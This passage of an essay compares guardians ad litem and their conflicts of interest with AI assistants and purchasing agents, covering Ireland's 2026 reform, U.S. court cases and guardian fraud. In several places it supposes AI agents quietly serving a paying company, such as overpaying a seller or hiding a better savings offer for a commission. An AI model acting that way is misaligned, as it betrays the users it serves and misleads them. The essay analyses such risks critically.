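On 23 June 2026 Ireland gave this job to a unit of its Department of Children. Until then, Irish GALs had mostly been self-employed or worked through one of three private organizations. Pat Bergin, the director of the new service, described the old practice in The Irish Times' *Director of child rights advocacy ‘unconcerned’ about litigation threat* (2026). After a judge decided that a child needed a GAL, lawyers or social workers for Tusla, the state's child and family agency, contacted one. The GAL met the child, wrote reports and hired a solicitor, and Tusla paid them both.

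This was an odd arrangement, because Tusla is the agency that asks courts to take children into care, and GALs often want it to do something it hasn't done. The Irish Times' *Contentious role of guardians representing children in court* describes a girl who needed specialist therapy. Her social worker had asked Tusla to fund it privately, but Tusla put her on a long public waiting list. Her GAL knew how badly she needed the therapy, and when the issue came up in court, the judge ordered Tusla to provide it. Judges have also appointed GALs specifically to look out for children in care who had no social worker, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Judges vocal on children in care failed by State*. An audit requested by the Dublin District Court had found 685 breaches of court orders involving such children.

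The *Child Care (Amendment) Act 2022*, which created the new service, lets the judge decide whether a child gets a GAL, but the Minister for Children now chooses the GAL. Appointment is the default. A District Court judge can refuse only if the child's best interests can be determined without a GAL and, for a child able to form views, the judge has found another way to hear them. A judge who refuses must give written reasons.

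| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | The judge, from GALs who put themselves forward | The Minister, once a judge has ordered an appointment |
| Setting qualifications | No national regulator | The department, through a national authorization scheme |
| Paying | Tusla, at €125 an hour | The department, at €75,000 a year for its employees |
| Removing | The judge, with no set procedure | The Minister, who can substitute another GAL |

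The Association of Guardians Ad Litem of Ireland, which represents nearly all existing GALs, objected that GALs would lose their independence. Its chairman, the retired judge Dermot Simms, argued in The Irish Times' *‘It’s mind-boggling’* (2026) that the Minister would appoint and remove GALs at pleasure. He also pointed out that the department oversees Tusla. A GAL who asks a judge to make Tusla pay for a girl's therapy would be seeking money from an agency that answers to the GAL's own employer.

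Bergin replied that the unit would handle appointments and that the Minister would have no role in them. He told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that a civil servant with a duty to act independently is no different from an outsider with the same duty. In *Minister Foley announces new recruitment campaign*, the department also emphasizes that the law protects the independence of guardians ad litem for the first time.

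The Act requires a GAL to be independent, but only "subject to this Part", and the same Part lets the Minister replace a GAL. Section 35C doesn't require the Minister to give a reason or get the judge's agreement. Even if Bergin is right about how his unit will behave, a later minister could use the power differently without changing the law. A GAL may also be cautious about annoying their employer without ever being threatened.

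The association also objects to the new rules on lawyers. Under the old practice, a GAL could always hire one. Now the Minister must provide legal advice if the GAL asks for it, but in ordinary care cases provides a lawyer for court only if the Minister thinks this is in the child's best interests, after considering the judge's views and whether the GAL plans to apply for anything. In special care cases, which the High Court hears, the GAL always gets a lawyer. Mason Hayes & Curran, an Irish law firm, asks in its guide to the change, *Transformation to Guardian ad Litem services* (2026), whether it is fair for each parent to have a legal team when there is none for the child's voice. The association argues that the new rule breaches Article 42A of the constitution, which requires courts to find out children's views in these cases and give them due weight.

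The department had good reasons to change the old system. Nobody regulated it, and Bergin told RTÉ that about 3,500 children were thought to have a GAL but that "no one is 100% sure". The state's auditor had found no governing structure, no accountability and no consistency between regions. Some GALs had more than 100 children, and some earned as much as €200,000 a year. At €125 an hour, a GAL who earned €200,000 and had 100 children would have worked about 16 hours a year for each child. The Children's Rights Alliance, a coalition of children's charities, had wanted a national service for years and welcomed the plan to put it in the department.

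The GALs also had money at stake, since many would earn less on a salary of €75,000. But the reform doesn't look like a budget cut. The government approved just over €11 million for the service from June to December, which is close to the old rate of roughly €20 million a year, including lawyers.

The new service can look after each child better only if it has enough GALs. It has approval for 65.5 posts, whereas Tusla had been paying 107 GALs, although some of those did little of this work. If the new employees took on all 3,500 children, the average caseload would rise from 33 to 53. Bergin also planned a panel of GALs outside the permanent staff, which would lower that average.

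The service opened before it had filled its posts. The Law Society Gazette's *National GAL service formally begins work* (2026) reported that five new GALs had started the day before the launch, 31 more were close to signing contracts, and another 25 had applied successfully. Under the transitional rules, 95 existing GALs could keep their existing cases for up to 12 months, but this left new cases to a very small staff. By mid-September, 50 children whom judges had found to need a GAL still didn't have one, according to The Irish Times' *Shortage of court advocates for vulnerable children ‘worrying’, former judge says* (2026).

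England had a similar problem after it created Cafcass, its national service. Hayes, writing in *Community Care*, reported a campaigner's estimate that nearly a third of self-employed guardians had left because of changes to pay and working practices, and that some children were waiting up to three months. Shortages were back by 2009, when *Lack of guardians leaves abused children at risk* (Lakhani, 2009) reported that hundreds of children lacked an experienced guardian. Record numbers of children had come under court protection orders that year, so the national service was not the only cause. Minnesota's board planned to use only paid staff. It reversed the decision after protests, but by then its volunteers had fallen from more than 260 in 2017 to 12, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune. Stricter control over who may serve, and on what terms, can leave some children without an advocate.

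The Irish GALs' association went to court in June, arguing that the scheme compromises their independence, according to the Irish Times' *Advocates for children’s rights in court bring challenge to new Government regime* (2026). The Currency, an Irish business news site, reported that the defendants are the Minister, Ireland and the Attorney General. The High Court does not appear to have ruled yet. The department has described the arrangement as interim, and its page *Reform of guardian ad litem arrangements in child care proceedings* mentions longer-term plans for GALs within a new family justice system. Those plans might resolve Simms's objection if the new body isn't also responsible for Tusla.

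### A bankrupt company nominates the advocate

Imerys Talc America supplied talc for Johnson & Johnson's baby powder. Thousands of people sued Imerys, alleging that talc had given them cancer, and in 2019 it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. American bankruptcy law lets a company with asbestos liabilities set up a trust to pay claims. People who fall ill later must then claim from the trust instead of suing the company. Many of these future claimants are healthy and don't know that the case concerns them, so the court must appoint someone to represent them.

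Imerys proposed James Patton, a Delaware bankruptcy lawyer, to represent people who would get cancer later. The company had little reason to want a tough negotiator in this role, because it would have liked to put less money into the trust. The people already suing Imerys had little reason to want one either, because they would have liked the trust to pay them more and leave less for later claimants.

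Some of Imerys's insurers objected that Patton had a conflict of interest because his law firm was representing insurers in a separate dispute over asbestos coverage. They were unlikely defenders of the future claimants, whose claims they might have to pay. But people who don't know they are future claimants can't object, so the question reached an appeals court only because the insurers had their own reasons to raise it.

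The statute requires a representative for future claimants but doesn't specify how independent they must be. One possible standard was the bankruptcy code's "disinterested" test, which mainly concerns whether someone has a stake in the bankrupt company or an interest opposed to its estate. A person could easily pass that test and still be a weak advocate. In *In re Imerys Talc America* (2022), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, set a stricter standard. The representative must be independent of the company and the other parties, owe undivided loyalty to the future claimants, and be able to argue effectively for them. These duties are close to those of a guardian ad litem.

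The Third Circuit let Patton keep the job, accepting the bankruptcy judge's conclusion that his firm's insurance work didn't prevent him from meeting the standard. The decision lets an interested party nominate the advocate, provided that a judge examines the nominee. This is weaker protection than having the judge find someone, because the company can propose whichever qualified person it expects to be easiest to deal with.

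### An animal-rights group appoints itself

In American federal courts, a volunteer called a next friend can sometimes sue for a person who can't, without waiting for a judge to appoint them. (In Massachusetts, a court appoints the next friend who directs a child's lawyer.) Because anyone can volunteer, the courts require that the person be unable to bring the case alone, and that the next friend have a significant relationship with them and be truly dedicated to their best interests.

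In 2011 a crested macaque in Indonesia took several photographs of himself with a camera that belonged to David Slater, a wildlife photographer, who later published them. In 2015 People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued Slater for infringing the monkey's copyright. PETA acted as next friend of the monkey, whom the lawsuit called Naruto. Antje Engelhardt, a primatologist who had studied Naruto since his birth, was also a next friend in the suit, but she withdrew during the appeal, leaving only PETA, which had no closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal.

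In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that PETA could not be Naruto's next friend. PETA hadn't shown a significant relationship with Naruto, and in the court's view no one can be an animal's next friend unless Congress allows it. An earlier decision had held that animals could have constitutional standing to sue, so the court still considered Naruto's claim without a next friend. It ruled that the Copyright Act doesn't let animals sue.

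By then PETA had tried to settle. Slater agreed in 2017 to give a quarter of his future income from the photographs to charities that protect crested macaques. He and PETA asked the Ninth Circuit to dismiss the appeal and erase the trial judge's ruling against Naruto. The court refused. Naruto wasn't a party to the settlement, and erasing the ruling would have helped PETA more than him, since PETA might want to sue for other animals. In a footnote, the court accused PETA of using Naruto as an "unwitting pawn in its ideological goals".

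PETA could reply that a quarter of the income was better for macaques than losing the case, which happened next. But nobody had asked it to make that decision for Naruto, and nobody could have replaced it with a better advocate. PETA was certainly independent of Slater. It had appointed itself, paid its own costs, and was pursuing a cause larger than one monkey. A rule like Wisconsin's, which concerns ties to the other parties, would not have addressed the problem.

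### Who holds the four powers over an AI assistant

Someone who subscribes to an AI assistant at home chooses it, pays for it and can cancel, but doesn't set its qualifications. The developer trains the model and decides what it should be good at, which tests it has to pass and when to release it. A deployer can then add its own instructions. No American body licenses assistants the way a state licenses lawyers, although one proposal would have providers of AI agents register. The developer also has far more influence over the assistant than a trainer has over a GAL, because nearly everything an assistant does comes from how the developer built and trained it, while a CASA volunteer brings decades of life experience to a 30-hour course.

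The user also shares the other three powers. Their phone may come with an assistant already installed. An advertiser or a shop may pay for some or all of a service that seems free, and the payer's interests may then compete with the user's. Under a rule like Wisconsin's, the shopping agent that paid $450 because its company had a deal with the seller could not have acted for the buyer at all. The user can stop using an assistant, but the developer can also withdraw or change it without asking them. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users complained, and within days the company brought the old model back for paying customers.

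A common and serious reply to worries about the developer's power is that users can switch products. A Wisconsin child who dislikes their GAL has to persuade a judge to replace them, and an Irish child now depends on a minister, but a subscriber can move to a competitor the same day. This gives companies a reason to keep users happy. Users don't all have to be experts for this to work. If reviewers catch one assistant favoring its advertisers and enough customers leave, the company may fix the problem for everyone, including people who never noticed it.

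Switching assistants works best against faults that someone can see. GPT-4o's users could tell that their assistant had changed because they talked to it every day. The buyer who paid $25 too much had no such clue. A reviewer might discover the overcharge by running the same purchase many times, but would find it harder to show that an assistant's advice about a divorce or a pension slightly favoured whoever was paying. A user who leaves may find that the next assistant makes money in the same way, and may lose months of saved conversations that made the old one useful.

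Many people also use assistants that someone else picked. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to explain treatment options to patients. The hospital chooses and pays for it, the developer trains it, and either of them can replace it. The patient has none of the four powers, and switching products would mean switching hospitals. The patient can complain and ask for a different assistant, much as Ruby can ask a judge for a different GAL, but the patient's request goes to the hospital that bought the system.

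## What the advocate may do, and who can stop it

An independent GAL can still do careless work, so courts also limit what a GAL may do and let other people object. Most of these limits work because the GAL has to persuade a judge before anything happens to the child, whereas an AI agent that can spend its user's money can often do so without persuading anyone first.

### A custody case in Washington, D.C.

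Suppose Leo is nine and his parents are divorcing in Washington, D.C. His mother wants to move to Denver with him, and each parent says the other drinks too much. The judge doesn't have to appoint a guardian ad litem, but the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Practice Standards for Guardians ad Litem in Custody and Related Consolidated Cases* list a planned move, substance abuse and bitter conflict among the reasons to appoint one. The standards don't apply to neglect cases.

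The judge appoints the GAL in a written order that sets the nature, scope and duration of the job. The order gives the GAL access to Leo, his homes and his school. It also requires his parents to answer the GAL's questions truthfully and release his medical and school records, and the judge can hold a parent who refuses in contempt. Because these powers over a family are considerable, the order confines them to one case. Leo's GAL can investigate his father's drinking but can't enroll Leo in a school or manage money his grandmother leaves him.

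Some GALs go further than their orders allow. *A girl caught in a custody battle said she was raped*, from the nonprofit newsroom InvestigateWest, describes a Washington State custody case in which a judge eventually acknowledged that the GAL had exceeded her scope and failed to do her job. Parents, lawyers and domestic violence experts told the newsroom that other GALs had weighed in on issues nobody had asked them to examine, often without objection from the judge. A vague order makes this harder to stop. Colorado attorneys report that orders appointing GALs for adults are sometimes extremely broad and sometimes list no powers at all, according to *Colorado Lawyer*.

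Leo's GAL then investigates. If his mother says that a teacher smelled alcohol on his father, the GAL should talk to the teacher. The D.C. standards and the Missouri Supreme Court's *Standards with Comments for Guardians ad Litem* both tell GALs to examine the evidence instead of relying on other people's summaries. Missouri also requires a GAL to warn the court if they have too many cases to do this properly.

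The GAL should meet Leo somewhere familiar, such as his home, and spend part of the visit with him away from his parents. In Missouri, the GAL must also tell the child how to get in touch. The child still can't check the GAL's work, because a Missouri GAL should not show the file to anyone, "including the child", without the court's consent.

A D.C. GAL may write a report, which normally has to reach the judge and both parents at least five business days before the hearing. It should contain only what the GAL intends to present at the hearing and believes is supported by admissible evidence. If the report repeats a neighbor's claim that Leo's father was drunk at his birthday party, the GAL should be ready to call the neighbor as a witness. The GAL also can't discuss the case privately with the judge without the parties' permission, except to ask for an emergency hearing.

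Suppose Leo wants to stay with his father, but the GAL thinks he would be better off in Denver. As in Missouri, the GAL must tell the judge that Leo disagrees. Otherwise the judge might assume that Leo wanted to move, or had no opinion.

At the hearing, the GAL can call and question witnesses and make a closing argument. So can Leo's parents, and whichever parent dislikes the GAL's position has a strong reason to look for mistakes in it. If the GAL praises the school in Denver, the father's lawyer will want to know whether the GAL contacted it. Even if the father only wants to win, his lawyer's questions protect Leo from a careless GAL. Leo loses this protection if the parents settle, and the GAL may then tell the judge whether the agreement is good for him.

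The judge then decides where Leo will live. If the GAL could decide, Leo might be in Denver before anyone discovered a mistake. Because the GAL can only recommend, they have to give reasons that others can challenge while the outcome can still change. The appointment normally ends 30 days after the case is over and the time for an appeal has passed. A GAL who neglects the job can lose it sooner, and Missouri requires the judge to discharge an unfaithful GAL and appoint another.

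### Why the child's lawyer shouldn't also be a witness

In 2011 Daniel Getter, a truck driver in Florida, asked a Kentucky court for custody of his daughter A.G., who was almost 16 and lived with her mother, Fonda Morgan. The judge appointed a guardian ad litem, who interviewed the family, visited Morgan's home and filed a report recommending that A.G. have the chance to live with her father. At the hearing the guardian acted as A.G.'s lawyer, questioning witnesses and objecting to evidence. Morgan wanted to question him about his report. The judge refused because the guardian was "like [A.G.]'s representative", and later gave Getter primary residential custody.

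Kentucky's Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. Getter* (Abramson, 2014) that the trial judge violated Morgan's right to due process by refusing to let her question the guardian ad litem (GAL). The judge had apparently relied on the rule that a lawyer generally can't argue a case in which they are likely to be a necessary witness. But the GAL had already given evidence by filing his report. Morgan could question the people he had interviewed, but she couldn't ask him about his assumptions and possible biases.

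She could have asked the GAL why he had visited her home but apparently relied on Getter and A.G. for information about the home in Florida. She could also have asked why his report never mentioned A.G.'s best interests. Abramson suspected that he had been arguing for what A.G. wanted, although the trial judge had expected him to argue for what was best for her. A few minutes of questioning might have revealed this difference. The ruling came too late to affect the family, because A.G. had already turned 18.

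Combining the jobs of lawyer and investigator can also hurt the child. Suppose a girl tells her GAL in confidence that she skips school whenever she stays with her father. As her lawyer, the GAL should normally keep this secret, but as the court's investigator, the GAL should report it.

Kentucky judges in custody cases must now keep the jobs of investigator and child's lawyer separate. They can appoint a friend of the court, who investigates, writes a report, makes recommendations and answers questions about them. They can also appoint a guardian ad litem (GAL) as the child's lawyer. The GAL still argues for the child's best interests, but through witnesses and evidence, like any other lawyer. *Understanding the Ethical and Procedural Variances of FOCs or GALs* (Shiffman, 2025) adds that a friend of the court may repeat at a hearing what the child said elsewhere, but a GAL may not.

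| | Can report to the judge | Can testify | Faces cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. GAL (custody cases) | Yes, on evidence for the hearing | No, unless the law requires it | No, unless the law requires testimony |
| Missouri GAL | Yes | Yes | Possibly, after testifying |
| Kentucky GAL (custody cases) | No | No | No |
| Kentucky friend of the court | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Missouri's approach would have addressed most of Morgan's complaint, since a GAL who testifies there may have to answer questions. But it still makes one person responsible for both keeping the child's secrets and informing the court. Kentucky's solution separates those roles more clearly, but is more expensive. Abramson acknowledged that judges had liked the combined role partly because families couldn't afford two professionals, and because people presumed that a $500 cap on GAL fees in child-protection cases also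 applied to custody disputes.

### When the GAL gives up the case

A.G.'s GAL at least left the decision to the judge. In a 1987 Wisconsin case, the county alleged that six-year-old T.L. had suffered abuse, and asked the court to order protective services. His mother, E.H., wanted to fight the case and get him back. Her lawyer doubted her competence and asked the court to appoint a GAL for her. The GAL concluded that having T.L. back wasn't in E.H.'s own best interests, because she could not manage the burden of caring for herself or him.

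The trial judge found E.H. incompetent based on a psychologist's report, and ruled that her lawyer had to defer to the GAL. The GAL then waived E.H.'s right to contest the case. Even E.H.'s own lawyer had agreed to the outcome before the hearing. T.L. went into the county's custody for a year.

The Wisconsin Court of Appeals reversed the order in *In Interest of TL* (1989), also known as *E.H. v. Milwaukee County*. The court held that an appointed lawyer owes a client the same duties as a lawyer the client hires, and must be free to argue for what the client wants even if the guardian ad litem disagrees. It also held that E.H. had a right to a full hearing on whether she was competent.

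The GAL may have been right about E.H. The psychologist measured her IQ at 68, and her own lawyer said she couldn't understand the proceedings. But the GAL made a decision for her by waiving the challenge, and that left nobody to make the county prove its case. If her lawyer had contested the case, the judge could have heard both sides and might still have sent T.L. to the county.

The Wisconsin Legislature has since limited what a parent's GAL can do when an incompetent parent contests the permanent loss of parental rights. The GAL may inform the court about the parent's competency and help protect the parent's rights, but may not call witnesses or make arguments at trial, which is the job of the parent's lawyer. A Colorado appeals court went further and held that a GAL for a parent with an intellectual disability should not have argued against the parent's goal of reunification. The court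 reasoned that losing parental rights is never in a parent's best interests.

According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Jennifer M. v. Franz Maurer* (2009), an adult under guardianship may also have a separate lawyer present before the hearing, when the GAL interviews them for a report. The lawyer can stop the GAL from exploiting the difference between what the person wants and what the GAL thinks is good for them.

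Children have less protection. If Leo and his GAL disagree, a D.C. judge may appoint another lawyer to argue for his wishes, but doesn't have to. Missouri lets a GAL ask for such a lawyer. If the judge says no, the child has to rely on the GAL to describe a view that the GAL is arguing against.

### Why the child usually can't sue

During a Wisconsin divorce that began in 1990, allegations arose that the father had sexually abused the couple's two children, Paige and Kaitlin. One psychologist thought he probably had, another found no evidence, and a third couldn't say. The children's guardian ad litem, Dennis Massoglia, recommended giving custody to their mother, without specifically relying on the allegations. The judge believed the psychologist who had found no evidence, and placed the children mainly with their father. A jury later convicted him of sexually assaulting them.

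The children sued Massoglia for negligence. In *Paige K.B. v. Molepske*, Steinmetz (1998) wrote for the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a GAL in a custody case has absolute immunity for work within the role, even if the work was negligent. The court didn't decide whether Massoglia's was. Judges have immunity so that they can rule without fear that the loser will sue them. The court extended this immunity to GALs because they help the judge decide what is best for the child.

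The court also worried that, without immunity, some lawyers would refuse to serve as GALs and others might try to appease whichever parent seemed likely to sue. It accepted that immunity would leave some children harmed by a GAL's negligence without compensation.

Immunity also takes away a check that a child might have used later. A six-year-old can't tell whether a GAL is doing a good job, but may be able to at 20. In *Nichols v. Fahrenkamp* (2019), Alexis Nichols sued the GAL appointed in connection with her car accident settlement. According to the Illinois State Bar Association, she alleged that her mother had spent nearly $80,000 of the money on herself, and that the GAL had failed to monitor the spending adequately. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the GAL was immune.

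Courts differ on when a GAL is immune from suit. In *Collins v. Tabet* (1991), the New Mexico Supreme Court made immunity depend on whether a GAL in a malpractice case was helping the court assess a settlement or representing the child. In *Kimbrell v. Kimbrell*, it gave custody GALs immunity unless their alleged misconduct was "clearly and completely outside the scope" of the appointment. A precise appointment order therefore also helps settle whether anyone can sue the GAL.

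Steinmetz pointed to the checks that remain. A GAL who is a lawyer can face professional discipline, and the judge can reject the GAL's advice or replace the GAL. He thought the judge's supervision mattered most, and told judges to ask at every stage how the GAL had reached a recommendation and how much time the GAL had spent on the case. This is good advice, but hard for a judge with a crowded calendar to follow. It also wouldn't have helped Paige and Kaitlin much, because their GAL had recommended the parent who turned out to be safer, and the judge, who was also immune from lawsuits, had overruled him.

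### How often judges follow the advice

If judges nearly always did what GALs recommended, the difference between recommending and deciding would matter less. Figures for American GALs are scarce. The closest evidence comes from England, where the national service, Cafcass, studied 170 disputes about where children should live and whom they should see. Its officers had written welfare reports in these cases but were not acting as the children's guardians.

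Stowe Family Law's *Judges accept court welfare reports in more than 75 per cent* (2012) states that the final order completely matched the report in 107 of 140 cases, or 76%. In another 20, the order matched but was subject to further review in court. In eight there was some overlap, and in only five did the judge not follow the report. The researchers had excluded 30 other cases, some because they had been adjourned.

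These figures are consistent with judges deferring to the reports, but also with judges carefully checking reports that are good. A better test would give judges a few reports with deliberate mistakes and count how many of the mistakes they caught. Even a judge who always follows the recommendation may improve it, because a GAL who expects questions has a reason to visit the father's home before writing about it.

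### An AI agent with a credit card

Riedl and Desai's shopping agent had the buyer's permission to spend up to $500. It paid $450 for an item on sale elsewhere for $425, without first recommending the purchase to anyone.

The closest thing to an appointment order is the set of permissions the user or deployer gives the agent. A user might give it a card that works at three shops, has a $500 limit and expires on Friday. This can be stricter than a court order, because the bank can automatically decline a charge of $501, whereas someone has to notice when a guardian ad litem goes too far. But the agent can still make bad choices within its spending limits.

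Under agency law, an agent can commit its principal to a deal through either actual or apparent authority. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants done. It has apparent authority to do what an outsider reasonably believes it may do, based on something the principal said or did. A private instruction limiting the agent may therefore not protect a user whose conduct led a seller to believe the agent had more authority.

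The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent, so the user may have to pay the seller first. The user can't recover that money from the software, as they might from a human agent, and would have to try to recover it from the deployer or the developer. By contrast, if Leo's GAL recommends something foolish, the judge can reject it before it harms Leo.

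The agent also has no opponent to challenge its choice. Leo's father has a strong reason to contest a recommendation that sends his son to Denver, but the seller who is paid $450 has no reason to object. The shop that offered the item for $425 would have a reason, but it doesn't know about the sale.

A second AI system, preferably from a company with no stake in the sale, could take the father's role by searching for cheaper offers and arguing against the purchase. It would need a record of the offers the first agent found, not just the agent's explanation of its choice. Otherwise it would be in the same position as Morgan, who could read the GAL's recommendation but not examine how the GAL had reached it.

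No judge reviews the agent's purchase before it goes through. The bank checks for stolen cards but not for bad deals, and a court gets involved only if the user discovers the loss and thinks it worth suing over. This lack of oversight weakens any argument for giving AI companies the immunity that GALs have. The Wisconsin court could deny the children their lawsuit partly because a judge was supposed to be supervising the GAL.

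Companies could still make the court's other argument, that fear of lawsuits would make agents too timid or drive useful products off the market. A company shouldn't have to pay whenever a sensible fund chosen by its investment agent falls. That justifies requiring users to prove that the company was careless, but it doesn't justify preventing them from suing. Terms of service that exclude nearly all liability can leave a user about as badly off as Alexis Nichols, even though no judge has reviewed anything.

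### Asking the user to approve each action

The simplest way to add a judge is to make the agent ask the user before it acts. This turns the agent's decision back into a recommendation, and it works well for mistakes the user can recognize. Someone who wanted a flight on Friday will notice if the agent is about to book one for Saturday.

Asking for approval works less well when the user doesn't know what to look for. Suppose Rosa, who is 74, asks an agent to find a better account for her savings, and it asks her to approve moving $60,000 into a three-year account that pays 4.1%. She can check the amount and the name of the bank. She may not realize that she can't withdraw the money early without a penalty, or that another bank pays 4.6%. If she clicks "approve" without knowing this, she has formally made the decision but hasn't caught the mistakes that matter.

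Rosa's click may even make her position worse, because the company can later argue that she agreed. Under agency law, a principal who approves an unauthorized act afterwards, without knowing the material facts, generally isn't bound by that approval. Courts could treat approvals given in advance the same way, so that her click would count for little if the agent had found the 4.6% account and not mentioned it.

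The agent could also ask Rosa a better question, such as "Will you need any of this money before 2029?" She can answer that and the agent can't. She may be planning to replace her roof next year, for example. This is much like asking a six-year-old who wakes him in the morning instead of where he should live. The question doesn't help with the missing half a percent, though, because Rosa has no information about that.

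Frequent requests cause a different problem, because many users will stop reading them if an agent asks for approval fifty times a day. If users approve 99% of requests, the company can't tell whether the agent is excellent or the users are clicking without looking, which is the same difficulty as with the English judges. The company would do better to have the agent ask only about large or irreversible actions, and to make the others easy to undo. For example, the agent could hold Rosa's transfer for a week and send the details to her daughter or an independent adviser.

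## Conflicts of interest

Rosa's agent might miss the account that pays 4.6% because it searched carelessly, or leave it out because the other bank pays the agent's maker a commission. Rosa would see the same recommendation either way. Such a commission creates a conflict of interest, a situation in which the advocate, or whoever controls or pays the advocate, gains from something that harms the represented party.

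A guardian ad litem (GAL) can have a conflict of interest and still act honestly. For example, a GAL whose fee comes from a couple hoping to adopt can still tell the judge that the adoption is a bad idea. But a child can't tell whether a GAL has been compromised.

### Where conflicts come from

Most conflicts arise in one of four ways.

| | Human advocate | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else pays | A couple who want to adopt pay the GAL who advises on the adoption | An airline pays a commission on flights that a travel assistant sells |
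| Self-dealing | A guardian hires her husband's company to care for her client | A shop's assistant recommends the shop's own brand |
| Dependence on whoever appoints | A lawyer thinks about appealing a ruling by the judge who assigns next year's cases | A company that wants a hospital to renew its contract supplies the assistant that explains the hospital's treatments |
| Acting for both sides | A lawyer represents future cancer patients in the Imerys bankruptcy while his firm represents insurers elsewhere | One company's agents negotiate for both the buyer and the seller |

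Some conflicts of interest are much easier to spot than others. An airline's commission can be traced through a contract and a payment, but a lawyer who drops an appeal to stay on good terms with a judge leaves no record of the motive. The gain doesn't have to be money. PETA, for example, stood to benefit in future lawsuits from erasing the ruling against Naruto.

### When disloyalty pays

A simple model shows why supervision matters so much. Say that an advocate gains *G* by being disloyal, has a probability *p* of getting caught, and loses *F* if caught. An advocate who cares only about money will be disloyal when

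*G* > *p* × *F*

Walter is 82 and has dementia, and a guardian manages his savings. She could hire her brother's company to look after him at inflated prices, which would bring her an extra $20,000. If anyone found out, repayments, fines and lost work would cost her $100,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Who checks Walter's bills | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Guardian's expected profit |
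|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, if he were well | 50% | $50,000 | −$30,000 |
| A court clerk, once a year | 5% | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Nobody | 0% | $0 | $20,000 |

If only the clerk checks, the penalty has to exceed $400,000 before the guardian would expect to lose money by overcharging Walter. If nobody checks, no penalty is large enough to deter her. Making her repay only the $20,000 wouldn't deter her either, because she would still profit whenever she wasn't caught.

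The model leaves out conscience. Many guardians would never take Walter's money, even if nobody could find out. Others favor themselves without quite noticing, and a penalty does little to deter someone who believes her brother's company is the best.

An AI company faces the same calculation on a different scale. If a disloyal shopping agent earns its company an extra $10 on each of two million purchases, the company gains $20 million. Each buyer loses perhaps $25 and has little reason to investigate, let alone sue. But if the same instructions produced all two million purchases, an inspector could uncover the whole scheme by reading them once, whereas catching Walter's guardian would tell an inspector very little about other guardians.

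### Guardians who controlled their clients' money

The best-documented cases of disloyalty involve guardians of adults. *Guardianships* (2010), a report by the U.S. Government Accountability Office, describes 20 closed cases in which guardians stole or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people, many of them elderly. In Missouri, a taxi driver with a conviction for armed robbery became the guardian of an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease and embezzled more than $640,000. County workers found the man in the guardian's basement, dehydrated and wearing a diaper.

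Courts failed to screen guardians adequately in 6 of the 20 cases and failed to oversee them in 12. A Kansas social worker was guardian, conservator, therapist, landlord and service provider to at least one client, so he could pay himself from that client's estate with no one else involved. A conservator in Colorado went three years without filing the reports that would have shown his fees. Court examiners told the victim's family that they had neither the time nor the knowledge to deal with it.

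Even guardians who were caught often repaid very little. A Colorado accountant who stole $2 million went to prison, but by June 2010 he had repaid $4,366 of the more than $2.5 million he owed. A guardian in Washington State filed motions that contradicted a client's written wishes and generated $20,000 in legal fees for herself. She received a disciplinary letter and was still guardian to 86 adults when GAO published its report.

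GAO also tested how Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina certify guardians. Its investigators applied under two invented identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number. They obtained certification or met the requirements in all four states, and nobody checked the credit history or the number. GAO had deliberately picked states that didn't require fingerprint checks or lengthy training, so other states might have done better.

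We can't infer from these cases how common abuse is. GAO chose them because a court or agency had already found wrongdoing, and it warned that the results don't represent guardians in general. It had collected hundreds of other allegations but couldn't determine whether abuse was widespread. GAO later reported that the extent of abuse nationwide was still unknown, because courts lacked reliable figures on guardians, the adults in their care and cases of abuse.

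The guardians in these cases also controlled someone's property, which a guardian ad litem (GAL) does not. A GAL can sometimes help catch a guardian who abuses that control. In one of GAO's cases, an Iowa conservator misappropriated money from an 85-year-old woman, and her GAL reported that the conservator had refused to bring her clothes to the nursing home.

### A judge who approved the payments

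Some conflicts continue for years in full view of a court. In March 2026 CalMatters reported on Angelique Friend, a professional conservator (California's term for the guardian of an adult) in Ventura County. Piedmont Exedra published a version of the report titled *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband's company*. According to the headline, the judge approved every penny.

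Weeks later a newly appointed judge, Gilbert Romero, ruled that Friend had violated court rules in three cases by hiring her husband as her attorney at her clients' expense. According to CalMatters, he ordered her to stop hiring both her husband and his home-care company. But he could review only the approvals he had signed himself, not those from the years before. Friend told the reporter, Lyons (2026), that she had disclosed the relationships from the outset and that the court had repeatedly approved them. She said she was complying with the ruling but considering a legal challenge to its retroactive use.

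If Friend is right about the disclosures, the court knew about the conflict and attached no penalty to it. In the model, *p* was close to 1 and *F* was close to 0.

California's Professional Fiduciaries Bureau is supposed to stop self-dealing by fiduciaries. CalMatters found that the bureau had failed to stop conflicts that its own code of conduct prohibits, and that it largely relies on fiduciaries to report their own removal for misconduct. The bureau closed a complaint about one fiduciary because it had no contact information for the alleged victim, according to the Times of San Diego. Police later arrested the fiduciary on charges of stealing $2.5 million from clients, but she kept control of one client's finances for nearly ten more months.

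In a similar case in New York, ProPublica found at least 20 instances in which a guardian referred people in her care to her own health care company, which charged them $1.5 million. Judges allowed this for years, even after officials pointed out the apparent conflict. Journalists found these arrangements by looking through many cases, which a client with dementia or a judge hearing one case at a time is unlikely to do.

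### How a guardian ad litem's fee can matter

A GAL's opportunities are smaller. Leo's GAL could recommend that his parents pay a friend of the GAL's for counseling. The GAL's own fee is a more ordinary source of conflict.

Figures on what GALs earn and how many cases they carry are scarce, and the few that exist don't show how pay affects their advice. Under Ireland's old rate of €125 an hour, a GAL earned €1,250 for ten more hours on a case, whether or not the child benefited. A fixed fee creates the opposite incentive. Under Kentucky's $500 cap in child-protection cases, a GAL who values their time at $100 an hour is unpaid after the fifth hour. The GAL might then skip a visit to the child's school, or take on more cases than anyone could investigate properly.

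A salary avoids both problems but makes the GAL dependent on an employer, and Irish GALs now object to that dependence. CASA volunteers have no fee to protect.

### Travel assistants with sponsors

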